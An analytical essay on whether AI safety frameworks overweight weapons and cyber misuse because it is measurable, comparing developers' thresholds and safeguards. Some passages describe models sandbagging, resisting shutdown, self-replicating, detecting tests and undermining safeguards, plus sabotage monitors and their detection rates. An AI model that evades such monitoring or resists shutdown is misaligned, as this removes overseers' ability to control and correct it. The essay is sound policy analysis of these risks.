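# Do AI Safety Frameworks Give Too Much Weight to Weapons and Cyber Misuse Because It Can Be Measured?

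## Safety frameworks and the claim that they follow what can be measured

A safety framework is a public document in which an AI developer states which severe risks it looks for in its models, how capable a model must become before the company acts, and what the company then does. The first appeared in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to write one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models. Frameworks remain mostly voluntary, though California now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it.

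Safety frameworks tend to cover the same few dangers, and METR lists cyberattacks, the automation of AI research and help with biological weapons as the most common. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) used METR's tracker in April 2026 and found that nearly all the published policies set triggers for offensive cyber capabilities and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. One explanation is that these are the worst things a model could soon help someone do. A less flattering explanation is that developers have tests for these dangers and built their policies around the tests. That would be a streetlight effect, which means searching where it is easy to look instead of where the target is likely to be.

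### From a test to a safeguard

Suppose a company has just trained a model, Model A, and follows the rules in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In May 2026, OpenAI still described this framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Model A and its scores are invented.

Before any testing, the company writes a threat model, an account of how a particular kind of person could use an AI system to cause severe harm. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage that runs into the hundreds of billions of dollars. In the biological case, the person is a novice with a basic technical background who wants to make a known biological weapon. The company uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which stronger protections become mandatory. A model reaches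 OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives the novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to make the weapon.

Most of the field calls this assistance uplift, meaning how much more likely a person is to succeed at a harmful task with the model than with other available tools. The size of the uplift depends on which tools count as available. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, so help that rival chatbots already give still counts toward the threshold. Many analysts instead consider marginal risk, which is what a new model adds to the tools people already have. Zhang warns that such comparisons can mislead because a shared baseline is often hard to establish.

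Nobody can measure the risk directly by giving Model A to would-be terrorists, so the company measures proxies, which are quantities that stand in for the risk, such as a score on a biology test. OpenAI's tests cover five stages of developing a biological weapon, from the idea to the release, and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory work. To approximate what a determined adversary could get from the model, the testers use a version that almost never refuses and give it the best supporting software they have. Suppose the testers decided beforehand that a score of 70% would indicate that the model may have reached the threshold, and Model A scores 78%.

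The score goes into a report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders. The group can rule that the model has crossed the threshold, rule that it has not, or ask for more evidence. In this case, it asks for more evidence. Specialists spend some weeks red-teaming the model, which means trying to get dangerous help out of it. The company also runs an uplift trial, in which novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous work, some with the model and some without. The novices with the model do clearly better, and the group rules that Model A is High.

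Now the company cannot release the model until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It trains Model A to refuse certain requests, adds classifiers (separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs), watches accounts for suspicious use, and reserves the most sensitive functions for vetted laboratories. It also tightens security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because a thief who copied them could run the model without these protections. A further report matches each route to harm with a safeguard and evidence that the safeguard works. The Safety Advisory Group recommends release, and the company's leadership decides. If Model A had scored 55%, the group could have stopped at the first report and asked for nothing new.

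In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe the ideal form of this arrangement as two measurable proxies, one for the level of risk and one for how well the safeguards work. When the risk measure passes its threshold, the safeguard measure must pass one too. Actual frameworks are looser. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds "alert thresholds", which should trigger before a model reaches the critical level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the thresholds but separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following unilaterally.

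In every version that has thresholds, though, the safeguards depend on a judgment about capability, which is based mostly on testing. A risk that nobody has devised a test for is therefore hard to include in the process. This is the starting point for the streetlight criticism, which holds that the frameworks focus on certain risks because they can be measured.

### Why cyber stands beside weapons

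Developers group cyberattacks with weapons of mass destruction, though a cyberattack is not strictly one, because both involve a person who means to do harm and a model that makes that person more capable of it. Google DeepMind files CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation under misuse, and addresses all three by protecting the model's weights from theft and limiting what users can get out of the model. OpenAI requires the same standards of security and of protection against malicious users for models that are High in biology and models that are High in cyber. For cyber, OpenAI also asks for safeguards against the model itself, because a model that is good at breaking into computers could break through its developer's monitoring and isolation. "Weapons and cyber misuse" therefore covers people using AI to make CBRN weapons or carry out serious cyberattacks, and leaves out what a model might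 do on its own.

The weight a developer gives to this misuse, meaning the share of attention it gets, is hard to state because attention takes at least three forms: space in the framework's text, effort on evaluations, and effort on safeguards. A company could give two risks a paragraph each but put fifty times as much effort into testing for one as for the other. Frameworks also don't cover everything their publishers do about safety, so a company may be working on a risk that its framework leaves out. Anthropic points out that its usage policy and its research on societal impacts deal with concerns outside its framework, and Google DeepMind makes a similar point about its own wider practices.

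### The drunkard's search

The streetlight effect takes its name from an old joke in which a policeman finds a drunk man looking for his keys under a streetlight. The man admits that he lost them in the park, and says he is searching under the streetlight because that is where the light is.

The joke was in print by the 1920s. In a Persian version, the folk character Nasreddin loses a ring in a dark room and looks for it in the yard. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan brought the idea into the methodology of science in 1964, when he named it the principle of the drunkard's search and complained that the habit spoiled much of the effort in behavioral science. In *The drunkard's search in behavioral science*, Farris (1968) argued that his own colleagues kept applying their discipline to management wherever it was easier to look.

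People use the joke in arguments about AI to describe at least three different faults, and evidence for one is not evidence for another.

A developer would make the drunk's mistake of looking in the wrong place if it concentrated on biological weapons when the greater danger lay in, say, the slow loss of human control over important decisions. Even excellent tests would not correct this mistake, because the developer would have chosen the wrong risk to study.

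A company may choose the right danger to test for and still read too much into a test score. PhilTech Talks' *The Streetlight Effect in AI Safety Assessments*, the abstract of a talk by a philosopher of AI, uses "streetlight effect" for this mistake of trusting a poor proxy. It criticizes the practice of asking a language model in a questionnaire what it would do in an imagined situation, then drawing conclusions about AI agents, which can actually take the action. The talk does not address whether developers should worry about pathogens.

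Testing first for the risks that can be measured may be sensible if developers remember that other risks exist and have not been examined. The trouble begins when they take good results on the measured risks as evidence that the model is safe overall. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis with input from over 100 experts, gives some sense of how many other risks there are. It has chapters on eight kinds of risk, with one on cyberattacks and one on biological and chemical weapons. The other six include scams and other criminal uses, influence and manipulation, loss of control, and effects on jobs. Having a chapter each does not mean that the eight risks are equally serious.

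### The charge in four premises

Put together as an argument, the charge against the frameworks has four premises:

1. Weapons and cyber misuse dominates the frameworks.
2. It dominates because developers can measure it.
3. The measurements reveal less about real risk than they appear to.
4. The effort displaces work on risks that matter as much or more.

No critic appears to have made the whole charge in these terms. It combines partial criticisms, most of which had narrower targets.

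Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management and found that most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The frameworks tend to stay with predefined categories such as CBRN and cyber. Stelling and colleagues also found safeguards against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped", with companies mostly describing open research instead of a plan. This gives some support to premise 4 but does not show displacement, since a safeguard can be missing because nobody knows how to build it. Stelling and colleagues also criticize the companies for thresholds that rest on words like "severe" with no measurable condition, so they do not object to measurement.

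Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, examined whether version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy could accurately measure catastrophic risk. The policy defined a catastrophe as devastation "directly caused by an AI model", and she argued that this excluded disasters with longer causal chains, such as an arms race set off by AI or the combined effect of many systems that are each harmless alone. Anthropic has since replaced that version several times, so her analysis is evidence about early safety frameworks, not the current policy. After OpenAI revised its own framework in April 2025, the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the company was downgrading or excluding key risk areas.

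Premise 2 has a plausible mechanism. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes CBRN risk as intentional and linear, with a direct path from a malicious person through a capable model to an attack. Testers can divide such a path into stages and write questions for each. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts CBRN risk with misinformation, where the harm compounds over time and may not come from a deliberate campaign. It is hard to say which test score would measure that harm. OpenAI also lists "measurable" among its five criteria for tracking a risk. This mechanism could produce the weighting, but that doesn't prove it did, because a risk can be both easy to test for and grave enough to deserve the attention.

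The full conclusion, that developers give weapons and cyber misuse too much weight because they can measure it, rests on premises 1, 2 and 4. If premise 1 is false, there is no unusual weighting to explain. If premise 2 is false, developers might still give these risks too much weight, meaning more effort than their severity, likelihood and responsiveness to effort justify, but for another reason, perhaps government pressure or the founders' convictions. If premise 4 is false, the risks that developers can measure may also be the ones that warrant this much effort.

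Premise 4 is the hardest to establish because it combines two claims. The first is about what would have happened otherwise. A company that hires ten virologists has not necessarily given up ten specialists in manipulation, and if its safety budget grew to pay for the virologists, they displaced nobody. The second is a comparison of value, in which "matter" has to include tractability, meaning how much risk a given amount of effort removes, because a terrible danger that no developer can reduce is a poor reason to move staff.

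Premise 3 is a separate complaint, and it can hold even if the weighting is exactly right. Someone who thinks an engineered pandemic is the worst thing AI could cause has the most reason to want good biology tests. The tests can also err in either direction. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected, and OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. If the tests miss danger, that is a reason to put more work, or at least better work, into weapons and cyber misuse. Premise 3 does bear on the main argument by weakening the developers' defense, because a company cannot cite its test results as proof that its effort was well spent if the results are weak evidence about risk.

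The defense of this focus is that weapons and cyber misuse could cause enormous, irreversible harm, and that developers have practical means of preventing it. Google DeepMind (2025) describes its framework as designed to address risks "in proportion to their severity". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, describes dangerous capabilities as low-probability but high-impact, and as infeasible to contain once they have spread. However, it names strategic manipulation alongside bioengineering and cyber operations, so it does not single out weapons. On this view, developers need measurement in order to act, because a company cannot keep a promise to add safeguards at a capability level it cannot detect. *In Defense of the Streetlight* (2019), a 4gravitons blog post about physics research, also defends starting with what is easy to study. It argues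 that scientists differ from the drunk who searches for his keys only under the streetlight, because they can use the light to build night-vision goggles and then search the rest of the park. For AI developers, that defense depends on whether methods developed for biology, such as uplift trials, carry over to risks such as manipulation and loss of control.

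## How much of each framework concerns weapons and cyber misuse

Whether weapons and cyber misuse dominate the frameworks, as premise 1 claims, depends partly on what counts as covering a risk. A company might just name a risk, or it might also set a capability threshold for it and say which safeguards it will apply once a model crosses that threshold. A framework that names ten risks but sets thresholds for only two looks much narrower if only risks with thresholds count as covered.

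### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, sorts dangerous capabilities into two groups. The first, the Tracked Categories, contains biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. In self-improvement, a model is High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a strong mid-career research engineer assisting each of them would, compared with how they worked in 2024.

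OpenAI requires tighter security for a model that reaches the High level in self-improvement, but not the protections against malicious users that it requires for biology and cyber. If a model reaches the Critical level in any category, OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

The second group, the Research Categories, has five entries and no thresholds. One is nuclear and radiological weapons. The other four concern what a model might do by itself: act for long periods without direction, copy itself and resist shutdown, perform differently on tests than in real use, or undermine its safeguards. Coverage is therefore uneven even within weapons. OpenAI has no nuclear threshold, and it prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones because biological weapons could do more harm, using the biological results as the indicator for both.

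Anthropic has revised its policy more often. Version 3.0 took effect in February 2026, Anthropic had reached version 3.3 by late May, and version 3.4 followed on July 8. The thresholds in Anthropic's current policy fill a table with four rows:

- **Known chemical and biological weapons.** The model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use them.
- **New chemical and biological weapons.** The model could stand in for a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom even a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The weapons in question could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.
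- **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** People rely heavily on an AI system that could plausibly carry out sabotage and so make a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- **Automated research.** Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace for reasons that probably include automation.

The table in Anthropic's current policy has no row for cyber, although in December 2025 METR still listed cyber operations among the risks that version 2.2 covered. The two weapons thresholds in that version applied to all CBRN weapons, whereas the current ones apply only to chemical and biological weapons. The missing row does not mean that Anthropic ignores cyberattacks, because the company says that its policy is not comprehensive, and it handles California's legal requirements in separate documents.

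Anthropic's plans for the four rows also differ in firmness. For known weapons, it promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, including classifiers and access controls. For new weapons, it extends protections at least as strong to a wider set of uses. For misaligned AI, it promises to publish Risk Reports describing its models' capabilities, their tendencies and its own monitoring, but it commits to no particular safeguard. For automated research, it lists projects such as logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for signs of trouble. It describes these plans more fully in a roadmap, whose goals it calls "not hard commitments".

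Google DeepMind has the widest range of thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the framework's third version, which added harmful manipulation to a list that already included CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Before releasing a model that reaches a threshold, the company reviews a safety case, a detailed argument that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level. For advanced levels of automated AI research, it also requires this review before large-scale internal use. The framework has thresholds for misalignment too, though its newest protocols for misalignment apply to the automated research levels.

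In April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels to its framework. A Critical Capability Level marks the point at which a model could raise the risk of severe harm if the company did nothing about it. Tracked levels are set lower, to help the company notice and assess less extreme risks sooner. They differ from alert thresholds, which indicate that a critical level is near. Tracked levels could widen the framework or deepen its coverage of risks it already emphasizes, depending on which domains the company applies them to. Flynn and colleagues write only that they apply "in certain domains".

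### Seven frameworks compared

The next table adds Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. It uses the versions of their frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, which the companies may have changed since. "Safeguards" means the company has a threshold for the risk and says it will respond when a model crosses it. "Threshold" means the company has a threshold but has not tied a definite safeguard to it. "Named" means the company mentions the risk without setting a threshold, and a dash means the risk is not on its list.

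| Developer | CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research | Loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (version 2) | Safeguards for biological and chemical; nuclear and radiological named | Safeguards | Safeguards | Named (four capabilities) | – |
| Anthropic (version 3.4) | Safeguards (two rows, chemical and biological only) | – | Safeguards (partly as goals) | Threshold | – |
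| Google DeepMind (version 3.1) | Safeguards | Safeguards | Safeguards | Threshold | Safeguards |
| Meta | Safeguards (chemical and biological only) | Safeguards | – | – | – |
| Microsoft | Safeguards | Safeguards | Safeguards (within "advanced autonomy") | – | – |
| Amazon | Safeguards | Safeguards | Safeguards | – | – |
| xAI | Threshold | Threshold | – | Threshold | – |

Some of these entries are judgment calls. xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which is too loose to count as a required response. Microsoft's four risk levels inform its decisions about safeguards but do not determine them, so a stricter reader might also move Microsoft down. Amazon says more plainly that its developers will apply appropriate safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. Meta says it will stop development if a model reaches the company's critical risk level and it cannot reduce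 the risk.

Counting each company's own categories gives the following shares for weapons and cyber misuse.

| Developer | Share of risks named | Share of risks with a threshold | Share of risks with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 of 8 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Anthropic | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| Meta | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Microsoft | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
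| Amazon | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| xAI | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | none |
| All seven | 15 of 28 (54%) | 14 of 23 (61%) | 12 of 18 (67%) |

Weapons and cyber misuse make up a larger share of the frameworks under a stricter standard for counting a risk, mainly because loss of control no longer qualifies. Four of the seven companies name loss of control in some form and three have a threshold for it, but none ties a definite safeguard to that threshold.

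Premise 1 is entirely true of Meta's framework, at least as it stood in December 2025. It is also true of Microsoft's and Amazon's, where the only other entry is automated AI research. It is less true of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have the most detailed lists. Together, these three devote 6 of their 12 thresholds to weapons and cyber misuse, and Google DeepMind devotes fewer than half of its own.

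These numbers are crude. Anthropic divides chemical and biological weapons into two categories, known and new. Counting them as one would lower its share from a half to a third, though the total for all seven would barely change. The count also gives a one-line entry the same weight as a category with pages of tests.

The frameworks concentrate more on weapons and cyber misuse than the wider field does. The International AI Safety Report 2026 gives weapons and cyberattacks two of its eight chapters on risk. METR's comparison lists neither scams nor effects on jobs for any of the seven companies, though both have chapters in the International AI Safety Report. This difference is partly deliberate, because the frameworks are meant to cover only the most severe harms.

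Some smaller developers' frameworks cover a different mix of risks. METR found that Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, but not weapons of mass destruction. NVIDIA's includes discrimination at scale alongside CBRN, cyber offense and persuasion. By contrast, G42, based in Abu Dhabi, lists only biological threats and offensive cyber.

### When a cyber threshold is about the model itself

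The count treats every cyber threshold as a threshold for misuse, which is only partly right. In August 2026, OpenAI had early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might be Critical in cyber, and it had just had a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by pausing one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, keeping its largest planned training run on hold, and isolating the systems on which models run code.

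GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the first model that OpenAI had rated Critical in any form of cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's testing and safety, the company had encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored its reasoning and actions, and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. OpenAI aimed these measures at harmful cyber actions that the model's own misalignment could cause, as well as those that a malicious user could cause.

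OpenAI's cyber category therefore now covers some of what a loss-of-control category would cover, and the table understates the company's attention to loss of control. Anthropic's row on automated research, by contrast, is partly about misuse. Weapons development is one of the fields it covers, and Anthropic recommends that developers whose models cross that threshold show that no user, even one backed by a powerful state, has become much more likely to cause a catastrophe.

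These overlaps make it hard to draw firm conclusions from small differences in the shares. They matter less for Meta, whose list has no other category where the overlapping items could be counted.

### How a new risk gets onto the list

A framework's contents also depend on how its developer looks for risks not yet on the list. Stelling and colleagues assessed this in their study of the twelve frameworks. They scored each company on 65 criteria that draw on industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and gave reasons and supporting quotations for all 780 scores.

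Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall by using methods that some developer already uses.

One of the study's four dimensions is risk identification, which includes classifying known risks, searching for unknown ones, and modeling how a risk turns into harm. The median score was 16%, and a company that combined the best existing practices would have scored 47%. Most companies scored near zero on searching for unknown risks, which is part of this dimension.

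Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored written commitments, which may not match a company's practice, and that they checked whether each commitment was present rather than how good it was. They also scored Anthropic before it rewrote its policy in 2026. The scores don't measure how much weight a company gives to weapons. A developer could cover all eight risks in the international report and still score close to zero because it has no procedure for finding others.

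The finding matters for premise 1 because it suggests that the lists won't broaden without a deliberate decision. A framework with no procedure for finding new dangers will tend to keep its original categories. OpenAI's Research Categories are a partial remedy. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews them periodically, and they can become Tracked Categories, but this helps only with risks that somebody has already named. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework also includes what Flynn and colleagues call "systematic risk identification".

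### A wider list for regulators

OpenAI's share also depends on which document one reads. On May 28, 2026, it published a second, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act. The framework's four main risk areas are cyber offense, CBRN, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

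Weapons and cyber misuse make up two of the four areas on that list, compared with two of the three Tracked Categories in the Preparedness Framework. The older framework does not include manipulation in either of its groups, and it covers loss of control only through narrower capabilities, such as resisting shutdown. The newer list groups nuclear and radiological weapons with biological and chemical ones.

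The new framework does not replace the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says the new one applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to particular legal duties, and that the Preparedness Framework also includes practices that go beyond the law. The Preparedness Framework is therefore better evidence of what OpenAI would emphasize without legal requirements, while the new framework shows what the company is prepared to answer for before regulators.

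The regulatory list could still have practical effects. METR quotes a provision of the EU code that requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk they identify, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. A company that has signed the code and identifies manipulation as a systemic risk must therefore set some kind of threshold for it.

### Which way the weighting is moving

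Recent revisions have mostly reduced the share of weapons and cyber misuse. Google DeepMind's share fell from two of four risks to two of five when it added manipulation, if misalignment counts as a risk in both versions. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy covered CBRN weapons, cyber operations and automated AI research, so its share was two of three. The current version has dropped the cyber row from its table and added one for misaligned AI. Weapons now account for half the rows, or one of three kinds of risk.

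By contrast, OpenAI's last full revision, in April 2025, dropped persuasion from the categories it tracks and broke up an older category called Model Autonomy. OpenAI kept self-improvement as a Tracked Category but moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to the Research Categories, where they have no thresholds.

The next revision may reverse some of that. In August 2026, OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework, and promised to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. Those measures mostly address what a model might do without a malicious user.

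The old categories remain in use for now, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, has a section for each of the three. OpenAI rates both new models Critical in cyber and High in biology and chemistry (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). It also rates Astra High in self-improvement, and Astra is the first model with that rating that OpenAI has released to outside users.

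## Whether measurability decides which risks are included

Premise 2 is that weapons and cyber misuse dominates the frameworks because developers can measure it. OpenAI's framework supports this most directly, because it sets thresholds only for risks that can be measured. Anthropic uses other criteria to choose which risks to include, and its choices fit the premise less well.

### OpenAI's five criteria

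OpenAI treats a capability as a Tracked Category if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
3. Severe: at least one plausible threat model in the area ends in severe harm, as the company defines it.
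4. Net new: without frontier AI, the same kind of attacker could not cause the same harm at that scale or cost, using tools such as those available in 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

A capability that could contribute to severe harm but fails one of these criteria can still become a Research Category, which has no thresholds. Measurability is therefore necessary for tracking but not sufficient. Anyone can measure how well a model plays chess, for example, but chess isn't a tracked risk. If the criterion biases OpenAI's list, it does so by excluding grave dangers that nobody can test for, which leaves testable ones as a larger share of the list.

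Weapons and cyber misuse accounts for three of the eight capabilities that OpenAI names (38%) and two of the three that it tracks (67%). All five criteria together produce that increase, so it is a rough upper limit on the effect of measurability alone. OpenAI also gives two reasons for putting a capability in the research group. Some capabilities need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. Others do no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against tracked risks, and better tests alone would not get those onto the tracked list.

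Putting a risk on the tracked list changes how OpenAI responds to uncertainty about it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Uncertainty led to more caution for this tracked risk, but it is a reason to set no threshold for a risk that OpenAI does not yet know how to measure.

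### Mowshowitz's objection and the Research Categories

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, objects to the rule itself. He argues that a company cannot protect itself by defending only against dangers it can describe in detail, especially when the danger is a model acting on its own. The first version of OpenAI's framework had a category for "unknown unknowns", dangers nobody had identified yet. The second version dropped this category, which could not have met a measurability criterion because nobody can write a test for an unidentified danger. OpenAI now intends to revise the framework once a new danger becomes known. Mowshowitz thinks this defeats the category's purpose, which was to take dangers seriously before anyone had identified them.

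The Research Categories are OpenAI's partial answer. For each one, OpenAI promises to develop the threat model, work on ways to measure the capability, and publish summaries of its findings where feasible. It also lists a possible response for each. If a model might be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests), OpenAI would find a way around this or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's true ability. If a model could undermine its safeguards, OpenAI would have to show that the safeguards still work. For long-range autonomy, it would write a report on its safeguards against misalignment.

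OpenAI's responses for two Research Categories, undermining safeguards and long-range autonomy, apply only if the model is already High or Critical in a tracked category. When OpenAI published these rules in April 2025, it said that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cyber. Its newest models have crossed thresholds in both, so these responses are more likely to apply now than when OpenAI wrote them.

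Mowshowitz accepts the demotion of nuclear weapons to this group, because he considers biology by far the largest of the four CBRN threats, but he rejects the demotion of autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running. Results from a new benchmark, RepliBench, had just suggested that models were close to being able to do this, so the lack of a test cannot have been the only reason for OpenAI's decision. OpenAI's stated reason was that its threat models for autonomy were not mature enough. This overlaps with measurability, because testers who do not know how a harm would happen cannot tell which score should cause alarm. However, a company could have a good test and still lack a convincing account of the harm.

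### Four cases where measurability and severity come apart

The inclusion of biological weapons doesn't show whether premise 2 is true. They are both grave and testable, so a developer would include them whether it chose risks by severity or by measurability. Better evidence would come from risks that a developer would include under one criterion but not the other.

| Case | If measurability decides | If severity decides | What happened |
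|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons at OpenAI | Excluded | Included, unless too unlikely | Moved off the tracked list |
| Automated research at Anthropic | Test the easiest field first | Test the most dangerous field first | Tests AI research first |
| Cyberattacks at Anthropic | Included | Included only if catastrophic enough | Left out |
| Misaligned AI at Anthropic | Excluded | Included | Included |

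**Nuclear weapons.** OpenAI explained its decision to exclude nuclear weapons partly in terms of measurement. Basic information about weapon design is public, but the knowledge needed to build a working weapon is extensive and classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. The company also argued that an attack is less likely because an attacker would still face physical barriers, such as obtaining fissile material and specialized equipment. Both arguments favor exclusion, so the case does not show which one was decisive.

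This is still the clearest example of a developer taking a grave risk off its main list partly because it could not test for it. It fits the critics' argument poorly, though, because the omitted risk also involves weapons. If OpenAI had kept nuclear and radiological weapons as a fourth Tracked Category, weapons and cyber misuse would make up three of four categories instead of two of three. Even without a threshold for this risk, the company still builds safeguards against requests for help with nuclear weapons and tests how well its models refuse them.

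Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers any field in which fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research. It says that AI systems are probably strongest in this field, that the field is "more tractable to assess", and that faster AI progress could very quickly bring on all the other dangers in its table.

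The remark about tractability is an open example of streetlight reasoning. That reasoning determined where Anthropic looked first within a risk already on the list, but it had no evident bearing on whether the risk was included. The harm it could do depends on which field models automate first. If models automate AI research before weapons research, tests of AI research will give early warning about both. If they automate weapons research first, Anthropic will have been testing the wrong field.

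**Cyberattacks.** Cyber is among the easier dangers to test, since a tester can check whether an attack on a practice system worked. Anthropic nevertheless leaves it out of its core threat models. An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, explains how the company sets priorities:

- It looks for high potential damage combined with high likelihood. Sometimes it roughly estimates the expected damage, which is the probability of each harm multiplied by its size and added up over all the harms. At other times it reasons informally.
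- AI must have a clear role in creating the risk, beyond what other technologies and background conditions already contribute.
- The scenario must survive a comparison with history. Kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging get lower priority, unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern.
- The company considers some additional factors, including whether work on one threat would help with others and how hard it is to get early warning. The harder early warning is to get, the more appropriate it considers a focus on prevention.

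Measurability is not on this list. The factor about early warning works against a streetlight effect, because it gives higher priority to dangers that show few visible signs before they cause harm than to dangers developers can watch build up.

The appendix gives no reason specific to cyber for leaving it out, only the general one that close attention to a few risks will produce better safeguards than thin attention to many. It assigns the monitoring of cyberattacks to Anthropic's threat intelligence research. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund also found no explanation in the February 2026 policy for the removal of cyber, nuclear and radiological risks. They suggested that Anthropic may have come to think these risks unlikely to result in catastrophe. In the earlier policy, cyber had been a capability under "active assessment"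 rather than a formal category.

Anthropic's second Risk Report, from August, left out cyber risks. In a review titled *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) called this odd. He took the argument to be that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thought a developer has to deal with them in practice anyway.

The two companies also define severity differently, which fits that reading. OpenAI's definition includes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, which a cyberattack could plausibly cause without killing anyone. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic's higher bar for severity can explain why OpenAI tracks cyber skills and Anthropic does not. Ease of testing cannot explain this difference, since both companies can test for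 those skills.

Cyber remains important at Anthropic even though it is off the list. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), found no chapter, rating or threshold for cyber in the August report, but judged cyber the largest single cause of changes in the document. Cyber incidents during testing were the main reason that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Its evaluations had also found a large advance in offensive cyber skill in one model, Mythos 5, and the company withheld the model from general release until it had stronger safeguards. In a September report on misuse, Anthropic (2026) tried to measure how much AI had added to the speed, scale and depth of real attacks.

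The cyber case therefore disproves the claim that developers include every risk they can measure in their frameworks. They may still put more effort into risks that are easier to measure, since Anthropic measured cyber capabilities and acted on the results without having a threshold for them.

Anthropic included misaligned AI even though it warned that models "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". The February report justifies the choice by the size of the possible harm. Anthropic says it prioritizes forms of sabotage by AI systems that could make a global catastrophe at least 50% more likely, which would raise the expected harm from that catastrophe by at least half. It also expects early work on sabotage to prepare it for some of the other risks.

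Some parts of the problem can be measured. Anthropic's automated monitor caught 91% of attacks in 187 artificial transcripts, and all five in a set of real transcripts that researchers had altered. These figures show how well the monitor detects sabotage that people made up, but not how likely a model is to attempt sabotage or whether it would do so in a form the researchers had not imagined.

This is the strongest evidence against premise 2, because a developer that required risks to be measurable would have left misalignment out. Measurability may still affect how developers handle a risk once they include it, and it might help explain why no company ties a definite safeguard to its threshold for loss of control. Poor tests are one possible cause, since a company that cannot tell when a danger has arrived will hesitate to promise a burdensome response. Another possible cause is that nobody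 yet knows which safeguards would work.

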